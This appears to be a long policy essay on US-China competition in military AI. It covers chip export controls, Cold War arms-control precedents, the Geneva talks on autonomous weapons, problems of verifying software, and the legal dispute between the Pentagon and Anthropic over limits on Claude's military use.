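Japan's worst recent trade clash with China came from a security dispute over Taiwan, not from military AI. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users, two months after Japan's prime minister suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force.

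### Did military AI cause the restrictions?

The choice of targets is the strongest evidence that the United States wanted to deny China AI technology. It restricted the processors that train AI, then the memory those processors need, and finally the rental of the processors. American companies lost sales at each step. Washington also persuaded other suppliers to join and eventually closed the main route around its controls, both of which fit that aim. So does the exemption for recommendation systems, because a government that wanted to hurt Chinese technology companies in general would be unlikely to spare the systems that online shops and social media depend on.

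But American officials also want to lead in AI for commercial reasons, which they often cite alongside national security. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on AI chips in January 2025, the White House warned of cyberattacks in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but also said it wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The Trump administration never enforced those limits and formally withdrew them in the November rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised that rule for strengthening national security and protecting America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

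The November rule could also favour American business. In the five named countries, an American cloud company can get chips without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply. The Bureau can reasonably argue that American companies are easier to supervise, but those companies would want the exemption even if there were no military threat.

Taking revenue from chip sales is harder to reconcile with a purely military purpose. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. When the US eased its controls in January 2026, it also imposed a tariff on chips at the same performance levels (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Such payments don't make the chips less useful to the Chinese army. But the licences did come with strict conditions, so security still had some influence.

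The bargains over chips are more ambiguous. The United States allowed H20 sales in return for rare earths, which go into magnets that American weapons need. A government that cared only about military strength might accept that trade if the magnets helped its own forces more than the chips helped China's, so the deal does not prove that the security argument was never serious. It does rule out the idea that American officials considered every restricted chip too dangerous to sell, whatever China offered in return.

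The United States and China would probably have restricted trade with each other even without military AI. Their tariff war began in 2018, and the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, mainly over sanctions on Iran and fears about telephone networks. The controls on data-centre chips are much harder to imagine without AI. Military AI therefore seems to have been a real cause of those controls and an indirect cause of China's retaliation against them. It also seems to have given officials a respectable reason to protect a commercial lead they wanted anyway. Military AI had little to do with the tariffs that set off the most damaging exchange of 2025.

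The licences the Bureau grants under the November rule will be better evidence of its motives than the rule's text. If it mostly approves customers with no links to the Chinese armed forces and refuses the others, regardless of the state of trade talks, the military explanation will look stronger. If approvals rise when China buys more aircraft and fall when talks go badly, the rule will have become a bargaining tool, whatever its original purpose.

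## The negotiation record: can rivals agree on rules for new weapons?

Rival powers can bargain over metals and chips, as their 2025 trade truce showed. Bargaining over weapons is harder because each side has to believe the other is keeping its word while both prepare for a possible war. The United States and the Soviet Union partly succeeded, first by regulating how their navies behaved and then by limiting their nuclear forces.

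### What the Cold War agreements could check

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such harassment was common, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to control it. The agreement barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing vessels, and barred aircraft from staging mock attacks on ships. Each side had to give several days' notice of actions at sea that might endanger others, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

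The agreement needed no inspectors because an American captain could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at his ship, photograph it and send the picture to the next annual meeting. Both navies also had a reason to comply, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. Serious incidents became rarer, though this may be partly because relations were already improving in 1972. The agreement could not prevent deliberate clashes, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

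Nuclear limits also began with things each side could see for itself. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, because satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides fitted more of them to each missile. Limits on weapons that are easy to count can shift competition to those that are harder to count.

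Later treaties added inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, with each bomber counting as one warhead. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, and at a missile base they could pick one missile and count its warheads.

Even a few random checks can make cheating risky. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, declares one warhead on each, and secretly puts more on 40 of them. A check of one missile chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation. Ten checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of exposing the country, and twenty checks about an 88 per cent chance.

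New START also covered one of the new technologies, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider, because it rode on an intercontinental missile. Russia showed the glider to American inspectors in 2019. The treaty did not cover the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, which was a new kind of delivery vehicle rather than a new warhead on a familiar missile.

### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he said he wanted a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. Within days Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia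 would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

New START's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. Each side can still use satellites to count the other's silos, but not the warheads on each missile, so it has to trust the other on the most important number. A wider treaty would be harder to reach. Trump wants China to take part, but China, which has far fewer warheads, declined when New START expired.

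The inspections never resumed because relations between Russia and the United States broke down over Ukraine, not because a new technology had made inspection impossible. Good verification methods are therefore not enough, but they are still a useful standard for judging the talks on AI, which have never had any.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The main talks on AI weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. Their latest protocol dates from 2003. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

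In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a list of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without a human intervening. The elements include responsible human command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, a way to switch the weapon off where feasible, and safeguards against automation bias.

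At their Review Conference in Geneva in November, the parties then had to decide what to do with the list. They had several proposals to consider.

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
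| Peru's ambassador, as a committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), describes the mandate that the UN's final document gives an expert group on autonomous weapons. The group is to write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which should spell out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to these weapons and how to put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

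Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons gave up one phrase after another over most of a night, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft still called for the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, but the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, also confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

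The group's new mandate goes further than its last one. In 2023 the parties asked it only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), and now they have asked it to write the instrument itself. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), which is too generous. Any one state can still stop the group from recommending a treaty in 2028.

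### Who wants a treaty

The United States argued in a paper before the conference that a non-binding text would be easier to update and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

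China's position is less clear. It says it wants the United Nations to agree on rules for military AI, but it abstained in October 2026 when a General Assembly committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they combined several extreme features. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the definition would exclude almost any weapon with an off switch.

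The October resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without requiring a binding one (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Halfway through the Geneva conference, the group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

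Supporters of a treaty have a good argument against unpredictable weapons. The laws of war require a commander to judge whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, and nobody can judge that without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour people can't predict, and those that target people. According to 日本時事新聞, the committee complained that the experts left the ban on unpredictable weapons out of their final text even though it had broad support among them.

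The main argument against a treaty is that it might bind only states that don't have the weapons. Supporters could negotiate one without the holdouts. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference, and a group of states could also write a treaty outside the convention, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but it still stigmatized mines, and the United States used almost none for decades. The stigma seems to restrain states least when they expect to fight. Russia used mines heavily in Ukraine, the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

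The Geneva talks are an unusual case of rivals failing to agree, because the United States and Russia were on the same side. Each would apparently rather keep its own freedom than limit the other's. This could be because they fear a rival would cheat, but it could also be because they believe the weapons will be useful against weaker opponents.

An agreement in Geneva would also leave most of the dangers in a major-power crisis unaddressed. The experts' description excludes weapons when the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the time. It would therefore not cover Maven, which suggests targets for a commander to approve, or software that warns of a missile launch or advises a president.

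### Promises about human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. They gave up little by making it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

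The statement does not define "control" or "decision" and includes no means of verification. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, argues that the problem is larger than who controls the launch decision, because AI is used at many points in a system of people and machines. A president could make the final decision alone and still rely on an AI's assessment that missiles were coming. But the promise does rule out an American or Chinese Perimeter, and a shared public position gives officials in either country something to cite against a colleague who proposes one.

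In 2023 the United States launched a broader effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law and to guard against accidents, bias and unintended escalation. Horowitz counts sixty endorsements, but China and Russia have not endorsed it, so the declaration mostly coordinates countries that were already unlikely to fight one another. It is not legally binding, and American enthusiasm for such texts has faded. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a joint declaration, but the United States and China did not.

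American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In June 2026, Qi described the two countries as still exploring the possibility of dialogue on AI risks, through both officials and unofficial experts. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States had just restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The dispute over chips makes AI harder to discuss, because each side can suspect that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down.

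### Why software cannot be counted like missiles

Verifying a limit on missiles involves finding them, counting them and checking that the count stays true. Software defeats each step:

1. **Finding it.** Two identical drones can run different programs, one that waits for a human order and one that doesn't. A satellite photograph shows no difference.
2. **Counting it.** An army can copy a program onto a thousand drones in an afternoon. Destroying a copy in front of inspectors proves nothing, since another may exist elsewhere.
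3. **Keeping the count true.** Adding warheads to a missile takes a crew and special equipment. An army can replace a drone's software minutes after the inspectors leave.
4. **Knowing what it does.** An inspector with a full copy of a modern AI model still could not say how it would behave in every battle. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for looking inside such models are still immature.
5. **Protecting secrets.** Showing a rival the program could reveal how to deceive it. Missile inspectors could work around a similar problem by measuring neutrons from outside the missile, but software has no equivalent.

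AI may also have changed by the time negotiators finish, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. The Geneva talks began eight years before ChatGPT appeared and will run until at least 2028. This supports the American case for a text that is easy to revise. However, a rule about outcomes, such as a ban on weapons whose behavior nobody can predict, would stay relevant longer than a rule about a particular kind of program.

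### What could be checked instead

Rivals could check each other's conduct, as they did at sea. An agreement might require uncrewed aircraft to stay a certain distance from warships, or bar uncrewed submarines from areas where missile submarines patrol. Radar and cameras would show most violations in the air, whatever software the drone was running. Underwater violations would be much harder to prove.

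Human authorisation is harder to observe, but a military could keep records that it can't quietly rewrite. Each day it would run its log of attack orders through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code, and give the rival only the code, which reveals nothing about the orders. If the two sides later disputed an attack, the military could show the rival that day's log, and the rival could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. This would not prove that the log was true when written, or show whether the officer had thought before approving the attack or had rushed, as some Israeli officers said they did with Lavender.

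Rivals could cooperate on testing even without inspections. Qi suggests that China and the United States might eventually share some of their methods for testing military AI. Each side would worry that the other was testing one version and deploying another. But a country gains little by fielding weapons that fail, so it has reason to use a good test even if no one inspects its weapons.

Computing hardware is the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count, because a data centre big enough to train a leading model needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could compare the number of chips with sales records and electricity use. They would still struggle to tell a military project from a commercial one, and a limit on training would do little to stop an army from running a model it already had. A fixed limit would also weaken as training became more efficient.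 If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10,000 chips would allow a model that had once needed 80,000.

The verification methods that work best apply to large training projects and to visible behaviour. Theorists of escalation worry mostly about things that fall between the two, such as the software in a command centre. No known method would let a rival check that software without exposing its weaknesses.

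### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce risk through openness and communication rather than limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz consider them a more realistic start for AI than arms control, which they think may be premature. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, in which governments would share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

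Drones would need some rules that crewed ships did not. An autonomous boat may be unable to interpret a signal that a captain could answer, so it might have to broadcast that it has no crew and give a radio frequency on which its owner would reply. The parties would also have to decide what counts as a mock attack by a machine that may have no visible gun, and who gets the wreckage after a collision.

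Qi proposes in more detail what governments should say to each other after something goes wrong. They would use a special channel to establish whether an AI-related fault was real, whether it was spreading, and whether someone had faked it. The two sides would quickly share the time of the event, the systems affected, signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the fault. They would leave blame for later. This is sensible, since an argument about blame kept an American crew in China for 11 days in 2001.

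Any such channel is weak because an attacker can also claim to have had an accident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a strike on its ship was a mistake. If a rival would always report a real accident, but would also claim one after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, the claim raises that chance only to about 56 per cent. If the rival also grounds every drone of the same type, which it would always do after a real accident but after only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance rises to about 83 per cent. An agreement should therefore specify not only a telephone line but also visible steps that an attacker would be reluctant to take.

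A communication channel also works only if both sides use it. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold maritime safety talks, but the agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept up their yearly meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Naval officers ran those meetings and kept them out of the news, so neither government had much to gain by cancelling them in protest. A channel for AI incidents would probably last longer if it were run the same way.

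## Historical comparison: what is and is not new about the present rivalry

The 1972 naval agreement is a useful model for AI only if the present rivalry resembles the Cold War in relevant ways. The present rivalry should also be compared with an older arms race that ended badly.

Under laws passed in 1898 and 1900, Germany began building a battle fleet to rival Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than its predecessors that both countries had to start again with the new type. By 1912 Germany had largely given up trying to catch up and was putting more money into its army. The two countries went to war in 1914, though the war began with a crisis in the Balkans. The American and Soviet nuclear race began in the 1940s, produced tens of thousands of warheads and ended without a war between the two.

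| | Britain and Germany, 1898–1914 | United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1991 | United States and China today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops the technology | Navies, state dockyards and private arms firms | Governments, through their own laboratories and contractors | Mostly private companies for AI, governments and contractors for missiles |
| Trade between the rivals | Heavy: Britain took 14% of German exports in 1913 | Slight: about 2% of American exports went to the Soviet Union in 1979 | Heavy but falling: the United States took about 15% of Chinese exports in 2024 and 11% in 2025 |
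| How fast advantages spread | About three years for the dreadnought | Four years for the atomic bomb | Months for AI models, much longer for the best chips |
| How visible the weapons are | High | Low at first, then high for missiles | High for ships and missile silos, low for software |
| Whether retaliation is assured | No | Yes, from about the mid-1960s | Yes, though China has far fewer warheads |

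The present rivalry combines the heavy trade of the Anglo-German naval race with the Cold War's threat of nuclear retaliation. Neither earlier rivalry had both, so neither is a close guide. Two cases are also too few to tell which feature explains why only the first ended in war. Assured retaliation may have prevented direct war between the superpowers, but the two rivalries also differed in geography, alliances and much else.

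### Trade and its uses

Heavy trade between rivals is not new. In 1913 Britain bought more German goods than any other country did, and Germany was Britain's second-largest customer, after India. The trade extended to arms. Krupp, the German steelmaker, licensed its armour process to British firms and a fuse design to Vickers, and after the First World War it claimed royalties on British shells.

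The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the British Admiralty planned to use Britain's control of shipping, insurance and finance to wreck the German economy, and that the government backed away within weeks of trying it in 1914 because it hurt British and American business. Other historians think he exaggerates how far the plan went. If he is right, weaponised interdependence and the harm it does to the country using it are both at least a century old.

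Companies divide the making of a single product among many countries much more than they did in 1913. An American company may design an AI processor, a Taiwanese company may make it with Dutch machines, and a Korean company may supply the memory. The change since 1913 is one of degree, but it gives more countries the power to stop production and makes the effects of a cut-off appear sooner.

### CoCom

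Governments restricted technology exports long before AI chips existed. Britain banned exports of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843, but Americans copied the machines anyway. The closest precedent for today's controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994.

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members, eventually seventeen, met in Paris and kept three lists of controlled exports, covering arms, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods. Each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and any other member could block it. The United States usually wanted longer lists than its allies did, because they traded more with the Soviet bloc.

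The controls also targeted China. For most of the 1950s the allies kept stricter limits on China than on the Soviet Union, and the United States banned nearly all trade with China until 1971. CoCom loosened its rules for China in the 1980s, when China was a useful counterweight to Moscow, which suggests that the controls depended on politics at least as much as on technology.

It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones. The Soviet Union also worked hard to steal and copy Western designs, which suggests that it could not easily buy or invent what it needed. But a planned economy would probably have lagged even without an embargo, and the controls did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the United States in nuclear weapons, the technology that mattered most.

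The best-known violation of Cold War export controls shows how hard it is to measure their effect. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. But some had become quieter before the equipment was working, so the sale can't explain the whole improvement.

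A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that American export controls had cost the economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Critics disputed the estimate, but even $9 billion was only about 0.2 per cent of American output.

CoCom is weak evidence that denying technology works, or that it provokes war. The Soviet Union bought little from the West to begin with, so it had little trade to lose and few ways to retaliate. China has far more trade to lose and far more ways to retaliate, such as its controls on metals and magnets. Today's restrictions are therefore riskier than CoCom's for the countries that impose them, but both sides also have more to lose by escalating.

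### How fast an advantage spreads

Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and Germany's first ship of the type followed in October 1909. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Researchers can now check whether such gaps are typical using *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), which tracks when every state adopted each of 31 arms technologies, from early rifles to ballistic missiles and armed drones.

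*Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) shows a common pattern across 29 technologies. A few states adopt a weapon, others wait until it has proved itself, and then most adopt it quickly. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, but only a few of its allies copied it until Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 almost every state had it. The leading military powers typically adopted a new weapon five to ten years after the first user. Germany, for example, took six years to match the quick-firing field gun that France adopted in 1898.

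War and fear both speed the adoption of military technology. After accounting for lasting differences between countries, Hariri and Wingender found that a state at war in a technology's first ten years adopted it about 2.5 years sooner, and a state whose neighbour had adopted it did so about 3.2 years sooner. These findings fit the security dilemma. They also suggest that the wars in Ukraine and Iran could speed the spread of military AI, as Prussia's victories sped the spread of the rifle.

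AI models spread much faster. Companies release some of them as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American one was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

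These months aren't comparable with the years in the arms data, because Raschka measured how long it took one model to match another's test scores, while Hariri and Wingender measured how long it took an armed force to start using a weapon. An army may need years to connect a model to its sensors, train staff and change its procedures. The companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Running a copied model also requires chips, which have to be obtained separately.

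Even so, the short gap looks like a real change. Only a handful of countries could afford dreadnoughts, and a country that got hold of the plans still needed shipyards. A small state or an armed group can download a capable model the day it is released. A lead in models alone is therefore unlikely to give the United States or China lasting military superiority.

The arms data also show why governments want a lead in weapons technology. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, the side that started the war won about 89 per cent of the time if it had more advanced arms, and about 50 per cent if it had less advanced ones. The gap shrinks from 39 to 22 percentage points after allowing for the two sides' resources and political systems. These figures don't measure whether better arms make wars more likely to start, and the data exclude naval and nuclear weapons. States also choose when to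 attack, so those with better weapons may have won more often because they were better at picking weak opponents.

### What rivals can see, and whether they can strike back

Poor information made both earlier races worse, even though the weapons were huge. In 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The public demanded eight new ships and the government agreed to build them, but Germany had only nine dreadnoughts when 1912 came. American politicians made a similar mistake about a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. Some official forecasts had given the Soviet Union hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

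Secrecy and exaggerated fear also marked earlier arms races over battleships and missiles. The facts eventually came out because battleships can't be hidden for long and satellites can photograph missile silos. Software can't be checked this way, so an intelligence agency that overestimates a rival's military AI today may still be wrong in five years.

Retaliation is the largest difference between the naval race and the other two. A navy that lost its ships in a surprise attack could not destroy the attacker's cities the next day. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the head of the British navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should sink the German fleet in port before it grew too strong. The king told him he must be mad, but Britain could conceivably have done it without suffering devastating retaliation. No American leader could expect the same after a similar attack on China, which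 has some 600 nuclear warheads, including some on submarines. China has far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had, so it has more reason to worry about better sensors. But its ability to retaliate still makes the present rivalry much more like the Cold War than like 1914.

### Private companies and the Pentagon

Private ownership of military technology is also not new. Krupp and Vickers were private companies, and private yards built many of the dreadnoughts. But those firms depended on navies for their most profitable work, and the military was usually the first to use a new technology. Hariri and Wingender give the example of copper sheathing, which protected wooden hulls. The British navy fitted it to all its ships between 1779 and 1786, when only 3 per cent of British merchant ships had it.

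The public could use AI chatbots before most armies could, reversing the earlier pattern in which military use came first. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that national security now depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few technology companies. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has tested how much power this dependence gives a company.

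American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

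Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to overrule the government on what is lawful. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that commanders can't plan around a critical system if its maker reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals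 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before. On 28 February the United States attacked Iran while Claude was still suggesting targets inside Maven.

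The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and force the company to supply it, and his department kept negotiating a contract afterwards. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

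The label remained in force under the second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, noting that restrictions built into the model had more than once blocked requests from government users. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

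The two courts seem to disagree about the facts as well as the law. Lin found that the disputed limits existed only on paper, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used its model. She also attributed a much-cited set of refusals at a public health agency to its use of the ordinary commercial version. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

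Experts also objected to weapons during the Cold War. In 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against building the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them, and the work went ahead because the government owned the laboratories. Anthropic owned its model, so it could refuse in a way that Oppenheimer could not. But Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so one company's refusal changes little while competitors are willing to sell. To keep AI out of autonomous weapons, nearly all the leading companies would have to keep refusing, even under the threat of losing government business.

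Any such restraint would also be lopsided. Mishra and colleagues describe Chinese laws that compel companies to cooperate with the security services, under a policy of "military-civil fusion" that joins civilian AI firms to the armed forces. A Chinese company could hardly sue the defence ministry. Chinese planners may also doubt that American companies' limits mean much, particularly after the US government punished one for keeping them.

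### Is it an arms race?

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and American and Chinese leaders have since promised to lead in it or to become self-reliant. Many commentators call this an AI arms race. In a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued that an arms race involves unusually fast growth in military spending or forces, while military AI took up less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, so companies competing to sell it are no more in an arms race than companies competing to sell electric motors.

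More recent figures support both sides of the argument. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. That growth is rapid, but $9.2 billion was only about 0.4 per cent of the world's military spending in 2023. By contrast, Britain's entire naval budget grew by about 60 per cent between 1908 and 1914.

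Military budgets are often said to leave out most spending on AI, which is a good reason to distrust low figures but doesn't show that a race exists. The evidence that the United States and China are responding to each other is mixed. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, and China published its national AI plan that July. Three months is too short for one to have caused the other, and both governments had seen the same advances in civilian AI. The two countries have responded to each other more clearly over chips, but with trade measures rather than military ones.

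Scharre still worried that each military might put a system into service before testing it properly, for fear that its rival would do so first. This could happen even with small budgets and no arms build-up. Other critics, including Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in a 2018 paper, add that talk of a race could encourage governments to cut corners.

Scharre seems right that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race in the strict sense. The term better fits some parts of the rivalry, such as drones, hypersonic missiles and China's growing nuclear force, where each side is buying weapons partly because of what the other has. The distinction matters because the finding that arms races make war about three times as likely comes from build-ups of troops, ships and guns, and can't simply be applied to competition between software companies.

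### Inventing a technology or using it

If AI is more like electricity than a battleship, the country that invents the best model may not gain the most from it. Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain's experience with aircraft carriers is one example.

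Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also co-wrote *Engines of power*, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies, which requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Germany led the world in chemistry before 1914, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised production through many industries. Ding thinks that people who judge China's power by its patents and scientific papers overrate it, because China has been slower to put new technology to use.

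Adopting a technology quickly can matter more than inventing it first. Suppose one country develops a new AI model, but its army needs three years to put it to use. A rival that gets an equally good model six months later and needs only one year to adopt it will have it in service after eighteen months, half the time the inventor took.

The atomic bomb is the strongest counterexample. It worked the first time it was used in war, an existing type of aircraft could carry it, and the military hardly had to reorganise. A cyber weapon might be similar, since a few specialists could use it without changing the rest of the army. Some researchers also expect AI to speed up its own development, so the first country to reach a certain level could pull away before slower adopters caught up. Ding's evidence covers economic change over several decades, so it can't rule this out.

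Horowitz and Ding argue that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. They are probably right about logistics, intelligence analysis and command, where most military AI is now used, and less clearly right about cyber weapons. Their argument is mildly reassuring, because rivals can watch an army reorganise and retrain over several years and have time to respond. A government that believes only invention matters will see a much more sudden threat.

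### What would count as a real difference

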